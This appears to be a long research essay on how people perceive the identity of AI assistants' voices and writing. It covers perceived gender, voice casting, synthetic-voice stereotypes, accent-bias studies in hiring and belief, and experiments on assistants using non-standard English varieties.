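The evidence only partly supports the view that the voice belongs to educated speakers. A preference for standard English, especially American English, seems to be largely in place before raters compare any answers. But base models match the style of the texts they continue much more closely than assistants do, so the training text alone doesn't produce the assistant's manner. Llama also used its most characteristic words far more often than the scientists whose abstracts it continued. The reward model results would have been the strongest evidence that training actively favours these speakers' English, but they are uncertain for the variety as people actually write it.

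The rater view is more plausible because so much changes after the base stage, and because a slight preference could in principle grow into a conspicuous habit. There is very little support for the version that credits Nigerian or Kenyan English. Participants, most of them African, showed at most a slight liking for the words and seemed to dislike "nuanced". It remains plausible that raters anywhere, reading quickly, reward words that sound careful and important.

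The character view fits the evidence best. Many features of the assistant's manner appear to be linked inside the models, and Lu and colleagues had already found signs of the professional character in base models. But the view doesn't explain why an assistant should use "nuanced" so much more than real professionals do. Some process of exaggeration, probably in preference training, seems necessary to explain that. We also can't tell how much of the character any company intended, because the companies with the best-known assistants don't release the model versions that would show it.

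## Who users think is speaking

People who use an assistant don't see the training that shaped it. They form an impression of who is talking from the answers they read or hear, and they can be wrong about where the voice came from.

Many listeners seem to have mistaken Sky, one of ChatGPT's first spoken voices, for the actress Scarlett Johansson. In May 2024 Johansson called it "so eerily similar to mine" that her closest friends couldn't tell the difference, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), a different actress recorded Sky in her natural voice, and the company cast her before it first approached Johansson. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports this account. It reports that the Sky actress's original voice test sounded identical to Sky, and that her agent said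 OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*, the film in which Johansson plays an AI. OpenAI withdrew the voice anyway.

### Gender in written answers

Readers of written answers have much less to go on, but they still form a picture of the writer. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, ran five experiments with 1,552 people in the months after ChatGPT's release. In the first experiment, people watched a short video of ChatGPT performing a task, such as explaining evolution or helping with code. Of those who had to choose between male and female, 75 per cent chose male.

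In the second experiment, some people could also answer "neutral". Of these, 93 per cent did, 7 per cent said male, and nobody said female. So hardly anyone firmly believed ChatGPT was a man, though people leaned that way when they had to pick.

Wong and Kim also asked 400 people what human first name they would give ChatGPT. Excluding names that participants considered neutral, 81 per cent were male. "Chad" was the most popular, perhaps because it sounds like "ChatGPT", but even without the names beginning with "Ch", 78 per cent were male. Participants saw none of ChatGPT's writing during the experiment, although some had presumably used it before. The result suggests that the tendency to see ChatGPT as male doesn't depend much on its writing style.

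Psychologists found a similar habit among readers long before chatbots existed. When a story never reveals a character's gender, about three in four readers think the character is a man. People may assume by default that an unknown speaker is male.

The assumption changes with the task, though. In the last experiment, people who watched ChatGPT summarise a news article leaned slightly towards seeing it as male, while those who watched it give emotional support leaned slightly towards seeing it as female. Wong and Kim attribute this to a stereotype that links men with competence and women with warmth. Ashley Martin found something similar with spoken assistants. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people described the male ones as getting things done and the female ones as "helpful". They also thought of an object called Miuu as a "he" or "she", although the name was meant to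 suggest neither.

ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2023. *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) cites later research that also found a male default for gender-neutral chatbots, though the chatbot's occupation could alter it. In October 2026, the researchers had 1,060 American adults each hold five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. For each chat, the researchers instructed the model to express a different level of gender on a scale from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6), and participants then rated it on the same scale.

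When the instruction was to be neither masculine nor feminine (3 on the scale), the average rating was 2.73, a small masculine lean. This doesn't tell us how people hear the default assistant, because the researchers had told the models to chat informally, like a person, in messages of no more than 200 characters. Those conditions rule out most of what makes the default style recognisable, such as headings and long sentences full of nouns.

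Some participants took "aww" and "sweetie" as feminine and short, direct replies as masculine. One rated a model meant to be very feminine as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother". Another pictured a model meant to be neither feminine nor masculine as a "straight sixth grade soccer mom", though the instructions didn't mention age, sexuality or children.

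Neither Wong and Kim nor Fadaei and colleagues asked about race, class, age or nationality, so their results can't show whether users hear the default assistant as an educated American, a Nigerian office worker or a consultant.

In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied race in companion chatbots that had been assigned one. They gave three models a race, gender, income and age to adopt, and had them answer questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness. All three models answered more submissively as Asian men than as white men. They also answered both more aggressively and more submissively as people on low incomes than as people on middle incomes, a combination that Wang and colleagues connect with low social status. The researchers then interviewed 12 people who used AI companions. Some disliked overt signals of race but still expected culturally distinctive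 answers.

These portrayals were made on request. They show which stereotypes a model can produce, but when an assistant has no assigned identity, people may hear something quite different, or nobody in particular.

### What formal writing suggests about its author

Readers who have only a text may guess the writer's age and schooling from its register. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether AI models do this. Three students had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand for extra credit in a community college biology exam. The youngest, a boy of 17, wrote the most formal answer, which discussed happiness as a concept open to many interpretations. The oldest, a man of 45, joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the three writers. Lee tested each model on the boy's answer between 17 and 42 times,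 and the table shows the share of trials in which the model attributed that answer to each student.

| Model | Boy of 17 (correct) | Woman of 28 | Man of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 60% | 31% |

The bottom three models usually attributed the boy's answer to an adult, yet their average stated confidence across all three answers was between 73 and 88 per cent.

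The boy may well have written formally because a teacher was going to read his answer. When Lee reminded the models that writers adapt to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy across the three answers rose from 63 to 84 per cent, but the bottom three models didn't improve. When Lee mentioned that the answers came from a community college biology exam, however, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94 to 69 per cent.

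The task was easier when the models could choose from three people. When Lee asked them to estimate the ages without options, even the best model, Gemini, got the boy's age roughly right only a third of the time.

Older people often do write more formally, so there is some basis for guessing that a formal writer is older. Lee deliberately used answers that reversed this pattern. The study used three short texts about one subject and didn't test human readers on the same task. It shows that a model can mistake a register for an age group, but it doesn't establish how often that happens or whether people make the same mistake.

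If people associate formality with educated adults, the default assistant would sound like one to them, whoever wrote or rated its training examples. The classifiers used by Sourati and colleagues provide some support for this, since they more often predicted that an author was older and male after a model had rewritten the text, but their predictions don't show how human readers would judge it.

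Many readers may no longer picture a person. Paul Graham and Marcus Olang's client both took a formal word or style as a sign of ChatGPT. This fits the process Eckert describes. People noticed that ChatGPT wrote in a certain way, and now that style makes them think of ChatGPT.

### Casting a spoken voice

Speech nearly always suggests the speaker's sex, age and region, which text can leave open. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which synthetic speech gave people a stronger sense of a person than text did, even when they knew the speech was artificial. OpenAI expects speech to become the main way of using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). If it does, companies' choices of voice will affect more people.

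OpenAI cast its first voices through auditions. In May 2023, more than 400 actors sent in recordings of themselves reading ChatGPT's answers on subjects such as mindfulness and travel plans. The casting team picked 14 actors and narrowed the list further before OpenAI chose the final five.

Most of the criteria concerned the impression a voice should make. OpenAI wanted one that "feels timeless" and "an approachable voice that inspires trust", as well as warmth, charisma and a rich tone. It also sought actors from diverse backgrounds or who spoke several languages, but that criterion doesn't require the diversity to be audible. Choosing a voice that inspires trust could make an assistant seem more believable than it should, because ChatGPT uses the same voice for right and wrong answers.

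ChatGPT now has nine main voices, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* describes by temperament. Cove is "composed and direct" and Vale is "bright and inquisitive". Vale and Arbor sound British and the other seven North American, but the descriptions don't mention accents, as if the voices came from no particular place. Further voices are listed under a language or country, such as Hindi, French or Brazil. These labels help a Hindi speaker find a voice that speaks Hindi, but someone in Mumbai or Glasgow looking for an English voice learns only about its personality. One extra English voice, Bubbie, has no description, though its name is a Yiddish word for grandmother.

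### What listeners hear in synthetic speech

Words that describe temperament can also imply a social group. In *The Sound of Silencing*, Ross, Markl and colleagues (2026) used a voice generator from the synthetic speech company ElevenLabs to make three voices for each of ten adjectives, requesting "a voice that sounds" followed by the adjective. Five adjectives, including "competent" and "professional", concerned status, and five, including "friendly" and "kind", concerned warmth. None of the requests mentioned gender, race or accent.

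Sixty listeners from the United States and Canada each heard ten clips, about a second long, and described the speakers. Most listeners heard 26 of the 30 voices as men's, including all 15 status voices and 11 of the 15 warm ones. The four heard as women's were the three "kind" voices and one "friendly" voice. Most listeners also heard 28 of the 30 speakers as white. Eighteen voices sounded American to them, and nine, including every "educated" and every "polite" voice, sounded British.

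Ross and colleagues conclude that the system disproportionately produces voices that sound white, male, and American or British when asked for competence and other good qualities. Asking for status clearly affected gender but had little effect on race or accent, because the warm voices also sounded overwhelmingly white and mostly American or British. The system seems to default to a white American or British speaker and change the speaker's gender when asked for warmth.

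This evidence comes from one product and only three voices per adjective, but Ross and colleagues explain how such associations could sustain themselves. Companies attach labels such as "professional" to voices as though they were objective, although no feature of sound makes a voice professional by itself. A system that has learned the label then produces a similar voice for the next person who asks for a professional one.

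Casting a different kind of speaker doesn't necessarily change who people think they hear. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes IBM's attempt to build a synthetic voice that sounded like an educated, professional African American woman. Nineteen actors auditioned, and 17 African American IT workers in three focus groups helped choose among them. The finished voice read standard English, so only its sound could indicate race.

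Pinhanez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who heard the word "hello" correctly identified the speaker as African American, Hispanic or European American about 70 per cent of the time. But when Pinhanez's team played IBM's voice to a representative group of English speakers in the United States, the listeners couldn't identify it as African American, though African American professionals easily could.

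The general listeners overwhelmingly recognised a comparable white voice as white. This doesn't show that they could hear race well, because anyone who assumes that a professional-sounding voice is white would get the white voice right and the African American one wrong. The African American professionals suspected that other listeners made this kind of assumption, expecting a Black speaker to make grammatical mistakes, mispronounce words and have a small vocabulary. It is also possible that the voice had too few features of African American speech for outsiders to notice, but enough for people who knew that speech well.

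If a company cast a Black actor, most users might still think the speaker was white, particularly because the assistant's wording would be standard English. Exaggerating the accent might make more people notice, but members of the original focus groups had warned IBM about stereotypes. One asked for representation, "but don't give us too much representation".

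## Whether prestige speech makes people sound competent

People who picture a speaker usually also judge the speaker's intelligence and character. Psychologists and linguists have measured these judgments since 1960, almost always with human speakers. Their experiments show how a prestigious accent or a formal style can affect the judgments without the influence of people's beliefs about computers.

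### One speaker, two recordings

Suppose listeners think more highly of a lawyer from London than of one from Glasgow. The accent might be responsible, but so might the London lawyer's deeper voice or better argument. The matched-guise test rules out those other causes by having one person read the same passage both ways. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced it in Montreal in 1960. They recorded bilingual people reading a passage in English and in French, then mixed up the recordings so that listeners would take each one for a different person. Students rated each voice on traits such as intelligence, kindness and good looks. If one speaker's two recordings consistently got different ratings, the language had to be the reason.

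The English-speaking students rated the English recordings higher on several traits, including intelligence. So did the French-speaking students, although French was their own language.

*Students' attitudes towards an instructor's foreign accent and non-standard language variety* (Lybaert, Van Hoof and Plevoets, 2024) explains that researchers ask listeners about the speaker's personality, not the speech, so that they don't guess the study's purpose. Many later studies use a looser version of the method, the verbal guise, with a different person for each accent. This is easier to arrange because few people are convincing in two accents, but differences between the voices can affect the results.

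Listeners may rate a speaker on dozens of traits, but the ratings fall into a few groups. A speaker who seems intelligent usually seems successful and well educated too, and one who seems kind usually seems friendly. In 1985 Christopher Zahn and Robert Hopper applied factor analysis, the technique Biber used on grammar, to rating scales from earlier research. They found three groups, which they called superiority, attractiveness and dynamism (how lively a speaker sounds). Most researchers now call the first two status and solidarity.

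In *Accent and Social Class Effects on Status and Solidarity Evaluations*, 60 American undergraduates heard men with standard British or standard American accents, whom the researchers described as either lower-class or middle-class. The students rated speakers with British accents higher for status but lower for solidarity than speakers with American accents. Describing a speaker as middle-class rather than lower-class had the same two effects.

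People can also share a low opinion of their own group's speech, as the French speakers in Montreal did. According to *Regional language effects on accent perception and language attitude*, Cantonese speakers learning English in mainland China rated Cantonese-accented English low for status and competence but found it quite attractive.

### How large the difference is

The most useful figures come from hiring research. Schulte, Basch and colleagues (2024), in *Do ethnic, migration-based, and regional language varieties put applicants at a disadvantage?*, pooled 22 studies in which 3,615 people rated job applicants who spoke either the standard language or a non-standard accent or dialect. They expressed each difference as an effect size, like the *d* that Mire and colleagues used for reward models. This is the gap between the two groups' average ratings, divided here by the standard deviation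 of the ratings.

An effect size is easier to picture as a contest. Take one rating of a standard speaker and one of an equally able non-standard speaker at random. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that the standard speaker has the higher one is

P = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a *d* of 0.70, this is Φ(0.495), or 69 per cent. If the way people spoke made no difference, it would be 50 per cent.

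| What people rated | Effect size in favour of standard speakers | Chance that the standard speaker scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.70 | 69% |
| Suitability for hiring | 0.51 | 64% |
| Warmth | 0.17 | 55% |

Standard speech therefore improves how competent people seem much more than how warm they seem. The small average advantage in warmth may hide opposite results for different groups of speakers. Lybaert and colleagues report that native speakers of regional or colloquial varieties often do well on solidarity, while people with foreign accents tend to score lower on both scales.

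Two other pooled analyses of hiring found almost the same overall penalty. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, combined 139 effects from 4,576 people and got a *d* of 0.47, which means a standard speaker has a 63 per cent chance of scoring higher than a non-standard one. Maindidze, Randall and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews*, got 0.46. The three analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

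Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants*, a summary of the research by Schulte and colleagues, reports no evidence that professional human resources managers were less biased than other raters against applicants with a dialect or accent. Interviewers who spoke a non-standard variety themselves were no more lenient.

Outside hiring, the penalty can disappear. Lybaert and colleagues had an actress who speaks Dutch and Russian record four versions of a two-and-a-half-minute lecture on Pavlov's dog, using either Standard Dutch or the colloquial Dutch of Flanders, with either a Flemish or an Eastern European accent. They also gave the lecturer either a Flemish or an Eastern European name. Students and recent graduates each judged one version. These listeners noticed that the colloquial lecture was less standard, but they didn't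 rate the lecturer lower for teaching ability, status or likeability. They found her less likeable with the foreign accent but no less competent, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

*Where does a ‘foreign’ accent matter?* also found that accent had no significant overall effect on status when people in Germany, Spain and Singapore heard English spoken with Dutch, British and American accents. Accent mattered only in certain combinations of audience and setting. The settings included an audio tour, a lecture and a job pitch.

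Lybaert and colleagues suggest that short clips without context bring out stereotypes, whereas people judging a lecturer can go by the lecture. But a job interview also has a context, and bias there is well established. Local custom may matter more. People in Flanders, including educated people, normally speak colloquial Dutch, and some teachers use it in class, so it can hardly mark a speaker as uneducated. Standard Dutch can even count against a speaker in informal settings. Lybaert and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Flemish speech therapist who kept to Standard Dutch during informal talk got lower ratings on a scale that included being enthusiastic and funny.

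### Stereotype or effort

Hideg, Shen and Koval (2024), in *Hear, hear! A review of accent discrimination at work*, set out two explanations for the penalty. The first is that listeners use an accent to infer which group a speaker belongs to, then apply their beliefs about that group to the speaker. The second is that unfamiliar speech takes more effort to follow, and listeners judge the speaker more harshly because of that effort. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take something in.

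In the analyses by Spence and colleagues and by Maindidze and colleagues, how competent or high in status the speakers seemed predicted the bias. If the effort of understanding speakers were the main cause, the applicants who were hardest to understand should face the most bias, but neither analysis found this. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Spence explains that this needed testing because recruiters who don't want to look prejudiced can say that a candidate was difficult to follow.

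The effect of gender is also evidence against listening effort as the explanation. Spence and colleagues found that a non-standard accent hurt women's chances but not men's, and Maindidze and colleagues found a stronger bias against women. Effort wouldn't explain this difference, because a woman's accent isn't generally harder to follow than a man's. An accent can also help women. Hideg and colleagues describe research in Canada in which women with a Mandarin Chinese accent seemed warmer than women with a native accent, and so more suitable for work in traditionally feminine industries, while men got no benefit from the same accent.

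Listeners also judge some foreign accents more favorably than others. In *The effects of foreign accents on employment‐related decisions*, people rated applicants with French accents at least as highly as speakers of Standard American English, but the applicants' names also differed and may have helped. Roessel and Schoel (2018), in *Whats in an accent*, note that people usually like French accents more than Russian ones, just as they like French people more than Russians. Roessel and Schoel still suspect that listeners have some bias against non-native accents in general.

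In an older experiment that Lybaert and colleagues describe, Donald Rubin played American students a lecture by a native speaker of Standard American English and showed them a photograph of either a white or an Asian instructor. Students who saw the Asian instructor heard a foreign accent that wasn't there, and understood less of the lecture. If that result is right, a stereotype can make speech harder to understand, and people then blame the speech. But the result hasn't always held up. When Lybaert and other colleagues paired a native speaker's lecture with a Moroccan name and a headscarf, Flemish students reported no foreign accent. They rated the veiled lecturer as more professional when she spoke Standard Dutch, perhaps because she had exceeded their low expectations.

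Some evidence supports the effort explanation. Spence and colleagues found that the bias was stronger for jobs that involve a lot of communication, although Maindidze and colleagues didn't. Lybaert and colleagues also cite an American study in which students judged foreign teaching assistants to be as competent as native speakers if their speech was easy to understand.

*Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for each side. Employers listened to workers and estimated their ability in mathematics and verbal reasoning, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. They rated workers with foreign accents as less capable in both subjects, even after receiving a signal of each worker's test score. Difficulty in following someone's speech is a poor reason to doubt their mathematics, but employers were least willing to pay accented workers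 as much as others when the task was verbal, where they may have expected communication to matter.

Stereotypes probably account for most of the competence gap. The pooled analyses can't prove this, because a rater who dislikes an applicant for any reason may rate them low on both competence and hiring, which would link the two ratings anyway. The results on gender and mathematics are more persuasive because effort doesn't explain them.

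### Whether an accent makes a statement less believable

People tend to take information as true when it is easy to process. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, cite earlier findings that people considered "Woes unite foes" a more accurate claim than "Woes unite enemies", and were more willing to believe that Osorno is in Chile when the colour of the type made the sentence easy to read. Since foreign-accented speech is harder to process, Lev-Ari and Keysar expected people to believe it less.

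The researchers needed to keep prejudice about foreigners' knowledge from affecting the result. So participants first recorded a few trivia statements themselves, reading from the experimenter's list, and learned only afterwards which were true. They could then see that the people they were about to hear had also been reading aloud and had no special knowledge of the subject.

Participants next heard 45 statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can", from native speakers and from people with mild or heavy accents. They rated each one by marking a 14-centimetre line that ran from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The average mark was 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones. An accent lowered the average rating by about 5 per cent of the line's length.

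In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar told 27 people that the study was about whether hard-to-understand speech seems less believable. The penalty for mild accents disappeared, but heavy accents still averaged 6.9 cm, compared with 7.47 cm for native speech. They concluded that people can correct for the effort of understanding an accent once they know about it, but only up to a point.

The experiments were small. The first had 28 usable participants and only three speakers for each level of accent. The experiments also used verbal guises, meaning that different people recorded each accent, so the native speakers may simply have had more convincing voices.

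Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, tried to extend the finding and couldn't reproduce it. They played 65 students 48 trivia statements, a third in a native voice, a third in Korean accents and a third in Brazilian ones. The accents didn't reliably affect how true the statements seemed. They hadn't checked how hard the recordings were to follow, so the speakers may have been too easy to understand for a fair test.

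Their other experiments answer that objection fairly well. When they mixed a native speaker's statements with hissing noise or a babble of voices, listeners found the statements harder to understand but no less true. In another experiment, 60 students estimated the prices of products after hearing spoken reviews. A separate group had rated the accented reviews harder to follow than the native ones, at 3.5 against 1.1 on a seven-point scale. Good reviews raised the students' estimates a great deal, which shows they paid attention to the content, but the reviewer's accent had no effect.

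Lorenzoni, Pagliarini and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic and knowledge range lenience towards foreigners*, list four studies besides Souza and Markman's that found no effect of accent on belief, and one that found a partial effect. In *Would you respect a norm if it sounds foreign?*, 128 listeners found a foreign accent harder to understand than a native one but rated the foreign speaker as more pleasant. Their ratings of how trustworthy and educated the two speakers seemed did not differ significantly.

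In 2021 Lev-Ari and Katarzyna Boduch-Grabka reported that listening to a foreign accent beforehand made people more willing to believe speakers who had it, as one would expect if practice reduced the effort of understanding it. Barlow and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 with Polish-accented English, and FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust in What Nonnative Speakers*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed. Neither the accent nor the practice affected belief or comprehension. Barlow and colleagues point out that this result doesn't contradict the theory, because if the accent was no harder to understand, listeners had no difficulty to mistake for falsehood.

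The effect may exist for speech that is very hard to follow, but it is too unreliable to explain why people generally believe some speakers over others. Lev-Ari and Keysar also studied an unusual situation, in which they deliberately made the speakers' knowledge irrelevant. An ordinary listener would care whether the speaker knows the subject.

Lorenzoni and colleagues came closer to that situation by giving Italians written statements attributed to either Claudia, a student from Rome, or Svetlana, a student from Moldova. The readers judged unfamiliar facts slightly more true when they came from Svetlana, and rated her as more trustworthy. In an earlier trial, which asked how much sense such statements made, Svetlana's scored only slightly higher than Claudia's, at 2.99 against 2.95 on a five-point scale. Both women were described as equally good students with strong accents that their classmates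 mocked, so Claudia was not a model of prestige speech.

Researchers know much more about whether prestige speech makes people seem competent than about whether it makes others believe them. For example, an employer may well doubt an accented applicant's ability in mathematics but still believe the applicant's claim that ants don't sleep.

### Hedges, long words and plain prose

Accents matter only in speech. A style can influence readers as well, even when every version of a text is in standard English.

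The best-known experiment on hedging grew out of trials that the anthropologist William O'Barr and colleagues recorded in North Carolina in the 1970s. They noticed that witnesses of low social standing often hedged ("I think", "sort of"), hesitated, used many words such as "very" and gave answers that sounded like questions. They called this style powerless speech. Bonnie Erickson, O'Barr and two others then had people hear or read a witness giving the same evidence either in this style or without most of these features. They reported in 1978 that the more direct witness seemed more credible and made a better impression as a person.

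This is a rare case in which one style helped on both scales. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from hedges, because hesitations and rising intonation changed along with them. A hedge can also be accurate. A witness who is only fairly sure that the car was blue should say so, and a jury that finds the witness less credible for it is rewarding confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

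The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that long words can make a writer less impressive. In one experiment, he replaced simple words in graduate applicants' personal statements with longer ones from a thesaurus, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants. In another, people who read the more complicated of two translations of a passage by Descartes thought the author less intelligent. Oppenheimer attributed these results to fluency, arguing that readers found the text hard to read and blamed the author.

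Other research suggests that difficult prose does impress people. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 experiment by Chartprasert in which readers considered writers who used bureaucratic prose more knowledgeable than those who wrote plainly, but no more trustworthy. It also cites Thon and Jucks, who found in 2017 that technical language in online health information made its author seem less honest and the information less credible. A patient could take technical terms as a sign that a doctor knows a lot and still wonder why the doctor won't explain things clearly.

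Markowitz (2024), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, tested perceptions of intelligence, credibility and trustworthiness together. The journal *PNAS* asks scientists to write a short summary of each article for non-specialists. Markowitz had GPT-4 write summaries from the articles' abstracts, following the journal's instructions to authors. GPT-4's summaries used more common words and were more readable than the scientists' versions. In the first experiment with readers, 274 Americans each read three summaries and rated the scientist who had supposedly written each one. The summaries came from five pairs, each with a GPT-4 version and a scientist's version, chosen because their vocabulary differed especially widely.

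The simpler summaries made scientists seem more credible and more trustworthy, but less intelligent. When Markowitz repeated the test with 250 new readers and 20 pairs of summaries, the simpler versions again made scientists seem less intelligent. They also made scientists seem more credible and trustworthy, but these differences were no longer statistically significant. Markowitz suggests that the additional pairs differed less in vocabulary, which would have weakened the effect.

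So the loss of apparent intelligence is the more dependable result. But the loss may be larger here than in everyday reading, because Markowitz told the first group to judge by how each summary was written. The two versions also came from different authors and may have differed in content as well as difficulty.

The second group understood the science better after reading the simpler versions. The strongest evidence came from readers' own accounts of what they had read, which GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o scored for accuracy. The models may have given higher scores to accounts that echoed GPT-4's wording, but the readers also said they had understood more.

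Markowitz and Oppenheimer seem to disagree about whether difficult writing makes its author look intelligent. The most likely explanation is that their texts were difficult for different reasons. A biologist who writes about "transcription factors" needs the term, and a reader who doesn't know it may conclude that the biologist is clever. An applicant who writes "utilize" instead of "use" only makes the text longer, and readers can tell the longer word is unnecessary. This would also explain the finding about bureaucrats, if readers assumed that official language reflected knowledge of the rules. The explanation is a guess, because no experiment described here compared necessary with unnecessary difficulty.

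### Which cues are worth having

A standard accent has the most reliable advantage of all the cues in these experiments, but mostly in how competent the speaker seems. Technical or official prose can also make a writer seem more competent, but somewhat less trustworthy. Needlessly long words make the writer seem less intelligent.

Writers may not have to give up formality to be trusted. GPT-4's summaries used simpler words than the scientists' own but were just as formal by Markowitz's measure of grammatical style, which counts words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. Readers also thought the simpler summaries were more likely to have been written by a person. Using common words in formal sentences may therefore get a writer most of the trust that goes with plain language, though it probably won't make the writer seem brilliant.

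Confidence is the most worrying cue. The direct witness and the hesitant one gave the same evidence, so people had no factual reason to find the direct one more credible. A witness who was confident but wrong could presumably have had the same advantage.

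## Whether an assistant's style makes its answers more believable

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether whales can breathe under water, gets three neat paragraphs explaining why they can't, and believes them. At least five things could explain that trust. The paragraphs are in formal standard English, which people associate with education. They are long and easy to read. They contain no "I think" or "probably". They come from a computer, which the reader may expect to know such things. The assistant may also have been right every time this reader checked.

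A record of being right is a good reason to believe the next answer. The other four are good reasons only if they are correlated with accuracy. For example, a lack of hedging is useful information only if the assistant hedges when it is likely to be wrong, rather than always sounding sure.

An ordinary answer can have all these features at once, so researchers can separate their effects only by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same.

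| Possible reason for trust | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige of the English | Variety or register | Content, length and stated confidence |
| Length and ease of reading | Number or difficulty of the words | Content and stated confidence |
| Absence of hedging | "I am sure" or "I am not sure" | The answer and the reasons for it |
| Reputation of the machine | The supposed source | The whole text |
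| A record of being right | How often the assistant was right before | Style and source |

### One assistant in two kinds of English

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, ran something close to a matched-guise test on an assistant. They recruited 498 Black Americans who use African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who use queer slang. Each person watched two videos, both under a minute long, and was asked ten hard questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. An assistant called Agent Red offered help in standard English for one video, and Agent Blue offered help in the participant's own variety of English for the other.

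Participants saw only the opening words of the agents' answers. Agent Red might begin "Of course, I think it's", and Agent Blue "Fa sho, I feel like it's", so participants had almost nothing except style to judge by. They then chose either to use the agent's answer or to work it out themselves. The researchers told them they would gain points for relying on a right answer, lose points for relying on a wrong one, and neither gain nor lose points for working it out.

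The results below cover the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 users of queer slang who noticed which agent was using their variety.

| Result | African American English speakers | Queer slang users |
|---|---|---|
| Used the standard agent's answers | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Used the other agent's answers | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Preferred the standard agent | 69.9% | 50.5% |

Speakers of African American English preferred the standard agent, with an effect size (*d*) of about 0.44 compared with an even split. They also trusted it slightly more (*d* = 0.19) and found it more satisfying and less frustrating. But they used its answers only 3.5 percentage points more often. People who had a favourite agent used its answers 73 per cent of the time and the other agent's 67 per cent. Stated preference is therefore a poor guide to how much people relied on an agent.

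Queer slang users split evenly over which agent they preferred and trusted the two about equally. They found the standard agent less frustrating, but the slang agent gave them a stronger sense of dealing with someone. The paper's abstract says they too relied more on the standard agent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

In both groups, people accepted about 70 per cent of the answers without seeing them first, from agents they knew nothing about. The scoring encouraged this, since working out an answer never earned points. Still, the variety of English evidently influenced their decisions much less than whatever made them accept so many answers from both agents.

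### Why people preferred the standard agent

Prestige is only one possible reason for the preference. GPT-4 may have imitated African American English badly, or people may have disliked hearing a machine use it at all. Basoah and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, and the comments give some support to each explanation.

Among speakers of African American English, 27 comments described the standard agent as reliable, compared with 10 for the other agent. One participant wrote that Agent Red "sounds like an intelligent being" and that Agent Blue didn't seem to know proper English. Listeners make similar status judgements about human speakers.

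Participants called Agent Blue unnatural in seventeen comments, and one thought it sounded like a prank. Their reaction is understandable, given openers such as "I'm wit it, think it's". The researchers had asked groups of five people which variety of English each opener belonged to, and kept those that at least four identified as African American English. A crude imitation can easily pass this test, because exaggeration makes a variety easier to recognise.

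Seven comments found the imitation disrespectful. One person objected to an AI using such language, especially if its programmer wasn't Black.

The queer slang users complained of disrespect more often, in 26 comments, and another 34 called the slang exaggerated. Yet they did not share the strong preference for standard English, which suggests that offence or poor imitation is not enough to create one. Enjoyment may have cancelled out the annoyance, since 156 comments expressed pleasure in the slang, including "I enjoy being called diva!"

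The openers also differed. The slang agent kept standard grammar and mostly changed the greeting, so that "Hi there, I'm somewhat confident it's" became "Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's". The openers in African American English changed the spelling, the grammar and sometimes the statement of confidence, and "I feel like it's" may sound less sure than "I think it's". The difference fits the prestige explanation, because people turned against non-standard grammar and spelling but not against slang in a standard sentence. However, a difference in hedging could also have produced part of the result.

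A fairer test would use openers written by speakers of African American English and tell some participants that the helper was a person. If those participants still preferred standard English from a Black colleague, discomfort with machines couldn't be the reason.

Nineteen comments suggest another explanation: people expect assistants to use standard English. One participant wrote that Agent Red "sounds normal and like an actual AI". If many users think this way, the default maintains itself, because each answer in standard English makes any other kind of English seem odder coming from a machine.

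### Language that suits the job

Expectations affect register as well as variety. In *Chatbots language design*, Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021) compared two registers of standard English. They took about 540 Facebook Messenger exchanges between tourists and three professionals from the visitor centre in Flagstaff, Arizona, and rewrote the professionals' answers to match the grammar of a collection of conversations written for people learning English. The new versions had more contractions, more pronouns such as "I" and "you", and fewer nouns, adjectives and prepositions.

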